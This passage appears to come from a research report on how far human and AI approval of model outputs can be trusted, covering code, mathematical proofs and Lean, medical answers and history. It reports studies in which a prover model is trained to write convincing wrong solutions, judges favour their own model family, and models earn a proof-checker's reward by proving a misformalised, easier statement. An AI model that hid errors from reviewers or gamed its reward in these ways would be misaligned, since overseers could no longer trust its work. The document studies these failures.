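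FrontierCode tries to make such standards checkable. Maintainers of 36 projects wrote down what they would require before merging a change, and the benchmark turns these requirements into tests, limits on the size of the change and instructions for an AI judge. One check runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they ought to fail. The AI judge assesses qualities such as readability, so this part of the score still depends on approval and is subject to the same errors. A model trained on the score could gain points by producing code that appeals to the judge, but it would get nothing for code that failed a required test.

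## Mathematics: final answers, written proofs and machine-checked proofs

How far human approval of mathematics departs from correctness depends largely on the form the mathematics takes. A computer can verify an entire proof if someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean. The proof has to cover every case, whereas software tests check a program only on the inputs that someone thought to try. Most mathematics is not written in a formal language. Many exercises and competition problems end in a number or formula that a program can compare with an answer key, and researchers still write most of their proofs in ordinary language.

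### Final answers

A problem from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament asks how many ways the numbers 1 to 7 can be arranged in a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20, counting rotations and reflections as different. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) compares two AI solutions. Both use the fact that 7 must stand between 1 and 2, and both find four ways to place the remaining numbers for each order of 1 and 2, which gives eight arrangements with the 7 in a fixed place. One solution then multiplies by the seven places where the 7 could stand and gets 56, while the other omits this step and answers 8. A hurried rater could approve either solution, but a program with the answer key would reject 8.

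Seeing both solutions together helps a judge who doesn't have the answer key. Four of the five AI judges that compared these two solutions preferred the correct one. Across five kinds of task, including competition mathematics, Guan and Du usually got better results when judges compared solutions than when they approved or rejected each one alone.

Even with an answer key, a simple program may reject a right answer because it is written in different notation. For example, "all real numbers except −4" means the same as "(−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞)". In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the key to a language model and asked it to decide whether the answers matched. Checked against human graders, the model accepted 1 of 275 wrong answers and rejected 8 of 525 right ones, so its false acceptance rate f was 0.004 and its discrimination was 0.98.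 It was this accurate because it only had to compare two answers, not judge the reasoning.

A matching answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning, though. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) collects 77 research-level problems that require proofs, many with follow-up questions that have a single answer. GPT-5.4 scored 75% on the follow-up questions but wrote a complete proof for only an estimated 49% of the problems. In one problem, the model must find a formula that counts a certain family of graphs, and the follow-up questions require the formula's value in three cases. GPT-5 worked out from theory what form the formula must have, computed some small cases and fitted the formula to them, which earned full marks. A model that guessed the form could have given the same three values without any proof, and training on final answers would reward both models equally.

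### Strict judges that reject correct answers

Without an answer key, a judge can go wrong by being too demanding. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), small models attempted each problem four times. If the answers differed, a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, checked the competing solutions. It had to quote every fact a solution relied on and list every condition the method required before calling the solution sound or flawed.

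The table shows how the larger model judged these solutions. The share of wrong solutions it passed follows from the ratios that Agrawal and colleagues report.

| Benchmark | Level | Correct solutions passed | Wrong solutions passed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 86.7% | 1.8% | 0.85 |
| MATH-500 | School competitions | 60.8% | 5.2% | 0.56 |
| JEEBench | Indian engineering entrance exam | 25.0% | 0.5% | 0.24 |

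On the hardest problems, the judge almost never accepted a wrong solution, but it rejected three in four correct ones. Agrawal and colleagues could not establish why. Solution length does not seem to explain it, because the solutions the judge called flawed on JEEBench tended to be shorter, and longer solutions offer more to object to. The strict judging procedure seems to have contributed. When the same model could reason freely before choosing a solution, 36.7% of the final answers on JEEBench were right, compared with 27.5% under the strict procedure and 24.0% for a simple majority vote.

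Used as a reward, such a judge would still favor correct solutions, since on JEEBench a correct solution was about 49 times as likely to pass as a wrong one. Learning would be slow, and if the judge consistently rejected unusual methods, training would discourage them. The false acceptance rate might not stay low during training, as Zhou's experiment on grade-school mathematics showed.

The small models were much worse at checking their own work. On GSM8K they were only 1.6 times as likely to accept a correct solution as a wrong one, and using their verdicts to choose answers lowered accuracy. In one case, a model correctly quoted a price of $4 for each mowing after the first four, then accepted a solution that charged for every mowing.

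### How well experts agree about proofs

Someone has to read a proof written in ordinary language to judge it, and experts often judge the same proof differently. In IMProofBench, each problem's author marks the AI solutions from 0 for no progress to 3 for a complete solution, without knowing which model wrote them. To test these marks, Schmitt and colleagues had several people independently grade the solutions to 18 of the questions, which gave 144 comparisons between two graders. The two graders gave the same mark in 56.2% of comparisons and were within one point of each other in 89.6%.

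Some of this agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Kappa is 0 when graders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Schmitt and colleagues report a kappa of 0.40, which implies that the graders would have agreed about 27% of the time by chance. Their actual agreement was two fifths of the way from that level to perfect agreement. Even a one-point difference matters, because it can separate a complete proof from one with a serious gap.

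Graders agreed on whether the final result was correct in 93.7% of comparisons, but on whether the solution contained faulty logic in only 66.7%. Two graders answering yes or no by coin toss would agree 50% of the time.

In some disagreements, the second grader had failed a correct proof because they didn't know that a theorem it cited existed. Graders who wrote the problems themselves should make this mistake less often. But graders also have to catch false claims presented as known results. Schmitt and colleagues found that a wrong solution often contained just one false step, stated confidently and sometimes called a "well-known result". Graders who accept or reject a step because of such phrases will misjudge some proofs, so they have to know the literature or look the result up. Asking several models doesn't always help, because different models sometimes took the same false shortcut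 independently.

Agreement is not much better on competition problems, even though their solutions are known. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025), experts marked 435 AI-written proofs from 0 to 7, using a marking scheme for each problem. Before discussion, two experts marking the same proof were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

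### A false proof that got full marks

Ma and colleagues used these marks to build ProofGrader, an AI judge. It gives OpenAI's o3 model a reference solution and the marking scheme, runs the model five times and combines the scores. ProofGrader scored proofs more than one point too high in 10.8% of cases and more than one point too low in 12.2%. These errors roughly balance, so its average score is close to the experts' average, although 23% of its individual scores are off by more than one point.

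o3 gives far higher marks when it grades without the reference solution and the marking scheme. One example is a problem from the 2022 Putnam competition for undergraduates, which amounts to a walk along a line with steps of fixed whole-number lengths. At each step the walker goes left with probability p, right with probability p, and otherwise stays put. The task is to find all values of p for which the walker is always at least as likely to finish at the starting point as at any other point. The answer is every p up to 1/4.

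The AI proof relied on a property called log-concavity. If P(k) is the chance of ending at position k, the property says that

$$P(k)^2 \ge P(k-1)\,P(k+1)$$

A distribution with this property has a single peak, and since the walk is symmetrical, the peak would have to be at the starting point. The argument works if every step has length 1, but it fails for a walk with a single step of length 2. The walker then can't end at position 1, so P(1) is 0, while P(0) is 1 − 2p and P(2) is p. At k = 1 the inequality becomes 0 ≥ p(1 − 2p), which is false for every p between 0 and 1/2.

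With the reference solution and marking scheme, o3 found this flaw and gave the proof 1 point out of 7. Without them, it called the proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7. The counterexample takes one line, but a judge has to suspect that the inequality is false before trying it. Similarly, the programmers who judged assertions usually suspected a mistake before they looked for an input that would expose it.

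ProofGrader itself sometimes makes the same kind of mistake. A proof for the 2024 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad depended on the claim that a certain expression is never negative. It is negative for some numbers, so the proof fails, but ProofGrader treated the claim as true and only lacking justification. It also gave too much credit to solutions with an elaborate structure or technical vocabulary.

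The judge without a reference generally overrated weak proofs the most, which is where overrating does the most harm. Proofs scoring 0 to 2 were overrated by an average of 1.7 points. Ma and colleagues inspected the 20 proofs on which the two versions of the judge disagreed most, and found that 16 were sophisticated in presentation but contained a fundamental error. Judges can also overrate proofs from their own family of models, which is a reason not to let a model supply its own reward. Even with the reference and the scheme, Gemini overrated Gemini's proofs by 1.42 points on average, but slightly underrated o3's.

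To test how useful ProofGrader's scores would be for training, Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and had different judges pick the best. ProofGrader's picks averaged 4.14 points out of 7, close to the 4.62 that always picking the best proof would have earned. When o3 only labelled each proof correct or incorrect, its picks averaged 2.48. Detailed marks seem to make a much better reward than simple approval, though they did not train a model on them. ProofGrader also needs a reference solution, which nobody has for an open problem.

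### Grading research

New research often has no published solution to compare with, and its proofs can be very long. The First Proof project, run by a group of mathematicians, shows how much work it takes to grade such proofs. *First Proof* (2026) set ten questions from its authors' own research, which they had answered without publishing the answers. The public and AI companies had a week to try them. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that AI models solved at least six, but that some of the solutions were nearly impossible to check. The organisers had not planned any formal grading. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the stricter test that followed between March and June.

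This time, mathematicians refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written them. According to Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch* (2026), they rated each one as essentially flawless, publishable after minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reported that the best model got six or seven of the ten basically right. Charts published by Harvard FAS show that some minor revisions corrected mathematical errors and others only citations, so a solution could receive a favourable grade despite containing a mistake. *RMA* (2026), a paper on a research-mathematics agent, had experts grade solutions from the first batch and recorded the verdict as "inconclusive" whenever they did not all agree.

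AI judges could take over some of this work. *QED* (2026) describes a system in which one AI component writes proofs of open problems and another checks them. In one configuration, the checker accepted 17 of 214 proofs, and experts then accepted all 17. That is encouraging, but with only 17 proofs, the true error rate among accepted proofs could still be as high as about 16%. The result also doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct.

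*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake. The team invited the public to prove formulas for mathematical constants such as π. A computer can check such a formula to many digits, which makes it very likely that the formula is true but does not prove it. Participants, nearly all of whom probably used AI, sent in 4,802 pages of written proofs and more than a million lines of code. The team analysed 137 solutions to the eight main questions, and reviewers judged 54 of the written proofs correct, 30 partly correct and 53 seriously flawed.

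The team then had three smaller AI models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, grade the same work with and without a procedure for comparing the written proof with the code. The model first summarises each separately, listing its problems, then checks the summaries for contradictions before giving a verdict. For written proofs, the procedure made the models stricter but no better at separating correct proofs from incorrect ones. False approvals fell from 7.1% to 4.9% of all verdicts, but the share of correct proofs that the models rejected rose from 28.4% to 35.8%. About 61% of the proofs were not fully correct, so f fell from about 0.12 to 0.08, while discrimination fell from about 0.60 to 0.56.

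It worked better for code, where false approvals fell from 23.6% to 11.7% of verdicts and agreement with the reviewers rose from 54.2% to 63.3%. These rates depend on the reviewers' verdicts, which are an imperfect ground truth. Only one person judged each part of a submission, and the reviewers of the written proofs used AI summaries and an AI assistant.

### Training for proofs that people can check

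Another approach is to train models to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), after finding that training a model only to get the right answer to grade-school problems could make its solutions harder to follow.

Their method trains a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution is correct, using problems with known answers. A larger model, the prover, is then trained in two roles. In the helpful role it is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. The verifier is then trained on the new solutions from both roles, and the cycle repeats. The verifier sees one solution at a time, whereas in debate, which researchers have also used in training on mathematics, the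 judge sees an opponent's objections.

As training went on, people working under time limits became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. So a model can learn to make its correct work easier to check, but much the same training can teach it to hide mistakes from people. The answer key kept the model from learning to mislead people in the helpful role, because a wrong solution in that role earned nothing, however convincing it was. If approval had been the only reward, the goal in both roles would have been to win approval.

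### What Lean checks

In Lean, a user states a theorem in a precise language and supplies a proof, and the program checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and theorems already proved. The check fails if any step is invalid, however well the rest reads, so a reader does not have to be convinced by the proof.

A Lean file can pass this check with gaps in its proof if its author marks them. The command `sorry` makes Lean accept a step without proof, and `axiom` adds an assumption. Software can find these commands. In the Ramanujan Challenge, reviewers judged that none of the Lean submissions with such gaps were correct, compared with 58% of the other Lean submissions.

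It is harder to tell whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Take the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2. Someone might write it in Lean like this:

```lean
theorem twin_primes (N : ℕ) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p > N ∧ q ≠ p ∧ (q - p)^2 ≤ 4
```

In words, for every number N there are two different primes p and q such that p is greater than N and the square of their difference is at most 4. In ordinary arithmetic, this means the two primes are at most 2 apart. But subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 101 equals 0. The condition therefore holds for q = 2 and any larger prime p, and the statement follows from Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would correctly accept this proof, but it would not be a proof of the twin prime conjecture.

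Real submissions also go wrong in this way. Sorani and colleagues examined four Lean solutions to one of the challenge's open conjectures. One was a complete and correct proof, one proved only partial results, and two never stated the conjecture in Lean. Benchmarks have similar faults. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, cites a June 2026 study of defects in Lean datasets.

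Still, people have much less to check. Sorani and colleagues note that a reader has to inspect only the definitions, axioms and statement, and can leave the proof to the computer. For a famous problem, many mathematicians will examine the statement. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time, together with a Lean version. Anthropic reported the same month on formalising Fermat's Last Theorem. As recently as 2025, Ma and colleagues described automatic translation of ordinary proofs into formal language as brittle and extremely challenging.

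Some major results are easy to check even without Lean. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which Sorani and colleagues count among the achievements of AI-assisted mathematics. The conjecture says that a system of polynomials has a polynomial inverse if a certain determinant is a nonzero constant. Anyone with algebra software can confirm a counterexample by computing the determinant and checking that two different inputs give the same output. Like the anagrams that raters judged so well, such polynomials are routine to check even though they may be extremely hard to find.

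### What a rater adds to a proof checker

Once Lean has accepted a proof, a rater's opinion of its validity adds almost nothing. The rater's opinion of the theorem statement matters more, and people may be bad at judging statements. The nearest evidence comes from the programmers who accepted about half of the wrong assertions they read. Like an assertion, a formal theorem is a short, precise claim that can look right but mean something other than what was intended. Lean experts may do better on theorems, but they would need to test the statement on simple cases as well as read it.

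In training, the reliability of Lean's check as a reward depends mainly on who writes the formal statement. If people write and test the statement before the model starts, the check is a verifiable reward and nobody has to approve the proof. A model that also translates the problem into Lean can earn the reward by proving something easier, as in the twin prime example. Someone then has to notice the difference, so the reward has the same weaknesses as human approval.

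Proof checking also doesn't show whether a theorem is worth proving. Glickenstein (2026) argues in *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* that graduate programmes should test mathematical judgment, which includes deciding whether a question is well posed, a definition is natural or an analogy is sound. Such judgments rarely have a ground truth, so developers who want models to choose good problems or explain proofs clearly will probably have to rely on approval. Approval is at least relevant evidence in these cases. If a mathematician finds an explanation clear, it was clear to at least one reader, whereas a proof can convince a mathematician and still be invalid.

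A valid proof also doesn't show that the person who submitted it understands it. In the Ramanujan Challenge, some people who submitted correct solutions had no mathematical training. Glickenstein suggests that oral examiners ask students where a hypothesis is used and what fails without it. The answers can reveal whether a student understands a proof, which a Lean file would not. They are weaker evidence than a Lean file that the result is true, because a person can explain a false proof clearly and confidently.

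## Medicine: what patients believe and what clinicians prefer

Medicine has no automatic checker like Lean, so researchers usually judge medical answers by asking doctors, and sometimes by following what happens to patients. Patients and doctors both approve bad answers. Most patients don't know enough to check an answer. Doctors know more, but they may stop checking once an AI has suggested an answer, and may prefer an answer for reasons that have little to do with safety.

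### What patients believe

For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had GPT-3, an early language model, answer 150 questions that people had put to doctors on HealthTap, an online health service. Four physicians rated the accuracy of each AI answer, with 56% of the answers rated high and 44% low. In the second of three experiments, 96 people each read ten questions, each with an answer from either a doctor or GPT-3, and said whether the answer was valid without knowing which had written it.

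Participants accepted 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. If low accuracy counts as wrong, the false acceptance rate f was 0.87, the false rejection rate m was 0.05 and discrimination was only 0.08. At these rates, people would approve about 91% of the 150 AI answers, 35 percentage points more than the physicians considered accurate. When asked to imagine themselves as the patient, participants were almost as inclined to follow low-accuracy advice (3.85 out of 5) as high-accuracy advice (4.00).

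One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which is treated with a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A reader who doesn't know what causes the condition can't tell which answer is right, and GPT-3's answer sounds suitably cautious.

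People also found the AI answers easier to understand than the doctors' answers, some of which were hurried and full of typing errors. That may explain why they rated GPT-3 above the doctors, but not why they accepted inaccurate AI answers, which they found about as clear as the accurate ones.

The actual rate of false acceptance was probably below 0.87. An answer that one physician called accurate and three called possibly accurate went into the low-accuracy group, although it may not have been wrong. The physicians also seem to have known that an AI had written the answers. Six other physicians who rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy. Physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers lower. Some of the apparent errors may therefore reflect the physicians' prejudice against AI.

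Telling lay people the source of an answer made less difference. In the third experiment, the label "doctor" raised their trust in accurate AI answers but not in inaccurate ones, and the labels otherwise had little effect. Landrum (2026) similarly suggests that a health message's design and audience may matter more than its source label.

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested one such design feature, a conversational style. They told 477 participants that the study was a test of a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent the assistant one question from a prepared set and received false information, written in either a more conversational or a less conversational style. One of the claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants found the false information more credible when the style was more conversational. Liao and Sundar's explanation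 is that people normally expect machines to be mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement, and that a conversational style suppresses this expectation.

The experiment also tested ways of making people check the answer. In the four versions McVerry describes, some people saw a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button before going on, some could click it if they wished, and the rest had no such option. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it.

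People who chose to click may already have been more suspicious, so comparing them with people who didn't could exaggerate the benefit. The compulsory button avoids this problem. But the assistant was wrong every time, so the experiment can't show whether checking helped people tell right answers from wrong ones or only made them more sceptical of every answer.

### Doctors who have seen the AI's answer

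Doctors can be misled too, even in their own specialty. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

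When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists graded 19.8% of mammograms correctly, down from 79.7%. The most experienced graded 45.5% correctly, down from 82.3%. A radiologist who accepted a wrong suggestion gave a wrong grade, so f was at most about 0.80 for the first group and 0.55 for the second. It could have been lower, because radiologists also make mistakes of their own. Experience helped considerably here, unlike in the experiments on reading code.

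These figures may overstate the problem in hospitals, where an AI product might be wrong less often than 12 times in 40. But they may also understate it, because radiologists who see fewer errors have less reason to look for them. The ten correct suggestions at the start resemble the good record that made people trust a wrong adviser in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

Flawed AI suggestions can mislead even doctors who have been taught about AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. For one randomly chosen group, ChatGPT's suggestions contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of the physicians consulted it, and those in the group with flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those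 in the group with error-free ones. Part of the difference may come from the first group missing out on correct help rather than accepting errors.

The difficulty of checking an answer matters in medicine, as it does in code. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that clinicians defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to confirm independently. It also reports that explanations of the AI's decisions don't consistently help and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

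### What clinicians prefer

Clinicians who rate answers for training usually compare two answers and choose the better one, with no recommendation to anchor them. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 such choices by more than 736 clinicians in at least 28 countries. The answers came from 13 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the clinicians did not know which model had written each answer.

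The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A score of −1 means an answer has notable problems and could mislead, and −2 means it is dangerous or seriously misleading. Elhassan and colleagues count both as failures.

The same clinician chose between two answers and scored both, so the choice can be compared with the scores. The safety contradiction rate is the share of comparisons in which the clinician gave the chosen answer a lower score than the rejected one. Elhassan and colleagues also report how often the chosen answer scored no higher than the rejected one, which includes ties. The table lists ties separately and also shows how often clinicians chose the higher-scoring answer when the scores differed.

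| Criterion | Chosen answer scored lower (contradiction rate) | Same score | Chosen answer scored higher | Higher-scoring answer chosen when scores differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% | 93% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 36.9% | 61.0% | 97% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 4.0% | 41.3% | 54.7% | 93% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 39.1% | 58.5% | 96% |

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety, but these figures are more favourable to preference than their conclusion. When a clinician thought one answer was safer, they nearly always preferred it. In a further 42% of comparisons, the clinician scored both answers as equally safe, so the preference carried no information about harmlessness.

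Those ties still matter for training because the clinician had to choose one answer anyway. The chosen answers tended to be longer, so a model trained on these choices would probably learn to write longer answers. In 19.8% of comparisons, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the safety criteria.

To find out what drove the choices, Elhassan and colleagues tried to predict them from different sets of features. They measured success with McFadden's pseudo-R²:

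$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\ell_{\text{model}}}{\ell_0}$$

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood, which measures how well a set of predictions fits the actual choices, and ℓ₀ is its value when every choice is treated as a coin toss. R² is 0 if the features don't improve the predictions and 1 if they predict every choice with certainty.

Accuracy and harmlessness scores predicted clinicians' preferences with an R² of 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness, which the team calls surface features, predicted them with an R² of 0.588. Whether an answer refused the request or sent the patient to a doctor predicted almost nothing. The team converts these results into shares of 48.3% for safety and 51.6% for surface features, which makes it look as though a little over half of clinicians' preferences came from presentation.

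But all the features together gave only 0.731, far less than the sum of the separate figures, so the surface features and safety scores must largely overlap. Adding surface features to the safety scores raised the figure by about 0.18, and adding safety scores to the surface features raised it by about 0.14. Either set alone could account for the rest. Such overlap would be expected if accurate answers also tend to be clear and complete. Completeness is also an odd thing to call a surface feature in medicine, because an answer about headaches that leaves out the warning signs of a stroke is dangerous.

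The weakest part of the argument compares whole models. Elhassan and colleagues ranked the models by clinicians' preference, with 1 for the most preferred, and report a correlation of −0.64 between rank and the rate of harmlessness failures. Taken literally, this means the models clinicians liked most were the most harmful. However, the paper's own table, which covers 12 of the 13 models, gives a rank correlation of about 0.07, and no result for the missing model could bring it down to −0.64. The table supports only the weaker claim that a model's preference rank is a poor predictor of how often its answers are harmful.

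Even the weaker claim is uncertain because the models did not answer the same questions. Each preference compares two answers to one question, while a model's failure rate is an average over whichever questions it received. The five models in the table that also read medical images failed on accuracy 26% to 42% of the time, compared with 0% to 18% for the seven text-only models. Harder cases could account for much of that difference. The team acknowledges this and says its results are not a guide to which models are safest.

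In the paper, clinicians preferred GPT-OSS-120B overall, although it had harmlessness failures in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranked second. The two models were so close in the ranking that clinicians would be expected to choose GPT-OSS-120B over Gemini 2.5 Flash only about 52% of the time. Preference therefore barely separated the two models, whereas a safety score would have shown a clear difference, assuming that they had similar cases.

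All of these results measure whether clinicians' preferences match their own ratings. A clinician who misses a wrong dose may prefer that answer and also rate it +2 for accuracy, and the case will then count as agreement between preference and safety. The contradiction rate is therefore not a false acceptance rate, and a low contradiction rate doesn't show that clinicians catch errors. Clinicians also agreed with each other less about accuracy than about harmlessness.

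Elhassan and colleagues suggest correcting the rankings by reversing any vote in which the clinician gave the rejected answer a higher score for harmlessness or accuracy. Developers could do the same with training data if they asked clinicians for scores as well as choices. The correction would change at most about 6% of the votes, and it would not help with ties or with errors the clinician missed.

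### Differences between specialties

The specialties differed enormously in how often answers failed. Elhassan and colleagues call an answer dangerous if it failed on either accuracy or harmlessness.

| Specialty | Dangerous | Accuracy failures | Harmlessness failures | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading ECGs (heart traces) | 89.9% | 86.9% | 24.4% | 1,226 |
| Pathology | 38.2% | 36.2% | 31.2% | 1,360 |
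| Reproductive health | 3.6% | 2.9% | 1.4% | 2,084 |
| Endocrinology | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 218 |
| General surgery | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 41 |

These figures show how many answers were bad, which corresponds to 1 − c, and not how many bad answers clinicians approved, so they do not rank how far clinicians' approval can be trusted. The ECG answers count as dangerous only because clinicians noticed that they were wrong. If clinicians reject nearly all of the bad ECG readings, the approval gap there could be close to zero. The near-zero rate in endocrinology could mean either that the answers were good or that clinicians missed the errors in them.

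Careless approval can depart further from correctness when more of the answers are bad. The gap could reach 90 points for ECGs but only half a point in endocrinology.

The ECG figure is also an uncertain measure of how bad the answers were. Fewer than a quarter of the answers in this category failed on harmlessness, so "dangerous" is a strong word for it. Most of the failures were misreadings of images by models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so they are weak evidence about medical knowledge or newer models. The paper's table of models gives ECG failure rates of 35% to 53%, which cannot average to 89.9%, so the two tables must count failures differently.

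At the other extreme, none of the 41 general surgery answers failed, but that is too few to call the specialty safe, because the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%. Part of the difference between specialties arises because some had simple questions and others had complicated cases. Endocrinology questions averaged 16 words, while intensive care questions averaged 98. Across the whole collection, answers to short questions failed on accuracy 24% of the time, and answers to long ones failed 39% of the time.

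The shares for surface features and safety scores come closer to describing how clinicians judge, and they vary less. The surface features' share was 66.4% in urology, 57.8% in surgery and 54.1% in internal medicine. These shares overlap as the overall ones do, so they don't show that urologists care less about safety. To show where clinicians approve the most mistakes, the collection would need answers with known errors across specialties.

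### AI judges of medical answers

An AI judge given the correct answer does reasonably well in medicine, but much worse than in mathematics. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) turned multiple-choice exam questions into open ones and had several models answer them. Medical experts and an AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then marked the answers as right or wrong, using the official answer as a guide. The experts marked 220 of the 743 answers as right, and the judge marked 270 as right.

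Cohen's kappa between the judge and the experts was 0.649. Together with the totals, this implies that the judge passed about 83 of the 523 answers that the experts failed (f of about 0.16) and failed about 33 of the 220 that they passed (m of about 0.15), so discrimination was about 0.69. When Luong and colleagues gave an AI judge the answer key to mathematics problems, f was 0.004.

The difference probably arises because a medical answer can include the official diagnosis and then add something false, whereas two formulas are either equal or not. A senior physician who reviewed 74 disagreements found errors in unnecessary extra content, invented medical terms, and answers less specific than the official one. The AI judge tended to rely on overlap with the official wording, while the experts paid more attention to clinically relevant errors. Experts also discarded 167 of the 1,200 items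 because the question was invalid, so an exam key is not perfect ground truth either.

AI models that judge answers about medical images do little better than guess when they aren't given the correct answer. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open-weight models answer questions about scans and tissue samples from five datasets. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh session, seeing the image, the question and the proposed answer. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, and their discrimination between right and wrong answers was only about 0.11.

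Among answers known to be wrong, the odds that a model would accept one were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if it had written the answer itself, even though it was not told who had. The likely reason is that the model read the same image again, with the same weaknesses, when it judged the answer. When models answered again without seeing their first attempt, they repeated the mistake or gave a compatible answer 79.0% of the time.

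The verdicts also depended little on the particular image. When Jin and colleagues swapped each image for a similar one from the same dataset, 66.4% of the wrong acceptances and 70.4% of the right ones did not change.

Jin and colleagues got better results by making the models test a specific detail. Suppose a model first says there is fluid around the left lung, then says the right lung on a second attempt made without seeing its first answer. The procedure turns this disagreement into a neutral question about which side the fluid is on. A fresh session answers the question without seeing either earlier answer, and the model keeps its original verdict only if this observation supports the first answer. The procedure lowered f to 0.40 and raised discrimination to about 0.22, which is still poor.

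The errors also persisted when models used these verdicts to revise their answers. Over five rounds of ordinary self-checking, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Depending on the dataset, between 67% and 96% of initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had been accepted. With the more specific check, accuracy stayed at 41.3%, so that check prevented the decline but produced almost no net improvement. Larger models may read images better, but a judge of any size will have the same difficulty if it shares the blind spots of the model it judges.

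### Why outcomes teach raters so little

Earlier experiments showed that people can learn from feedback when an adviser is unreliable, but feedback in medicine often comes too late and is too unclear to be useful. Suppose that 80% of patients with some minor illness recover within a week on useless advice and 90% recover on good advice. Most patients who follow the useless advice will get better, and they may well credit the advice. A doctor would have to follow about 200 patients on each kind of advice to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

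Serious errors can be even harder to learn from. If an answer tells people with a persistent cough not to worry, nearly all of them will be fine, and the few with cancer may not find out for months. By then they may have seen several doctors and tried several treatments, and everyone may have forgotten the original answer.

Raters of AI answers rarely get even this much feedback. The people in Shekar and colleagues' experiments imagined they were patients, and the clinicians studied by Elhassan and colleagues scored how good answers looked and had no record of what happened to anyone who followed them. Developers could instead check answers against the results of clinical trials, which compare enough patients to distinguish a treatment's effect from luck. But trials cover only some questions, and a patient with three illnesses and six prescriptions may not resemble anyone in them.

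## History, conspiracy theories and political claims

Nobody can repeat a historical event to test a claim about it, as researchers can repeat a clinical trial with new patients. To check an account of a famine, a rater has to find documents and testimony, consider who produced them and why, and read enough to notice what the account leaves out.

### Misleading without a false sentence

An answer about the past can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a government deported a minority, and a model writes that many families left the region during the war. A rater who looks this up will find that many families did leave, but the answer omits that the government forced them out.

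Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, give two similar examples: "population displacement during conflict" for a genocide, and "agricultural difficulties" for a state-organised famine. An answer can also mislead through false balance, for instance by giving equal weight to a documented massacre and its official denial.

To measure how often models do this, Ortu and colleagues collected 500 contested events from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. For each event they wrote two short accounts, one based on mainstream scholarship and the other on a distortion that a government or political movement had promoted. Five mid-sized models then wrote about every event in 11 formats, such as a textbook chapter, a museum label and a social media post. Three AI judges compared each answer with the two accounts and voted on whether it was closer to the scholarly one. If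 it wasn't, they scored it from 1 to 4.

The table shows the scale and the approximate results for one of the models, GPT-4.1-mini, when the prompts were neutral.

| Score | What the answer does | Share of failed answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Presents the distorted version as true | 0.8% | 0.1% |
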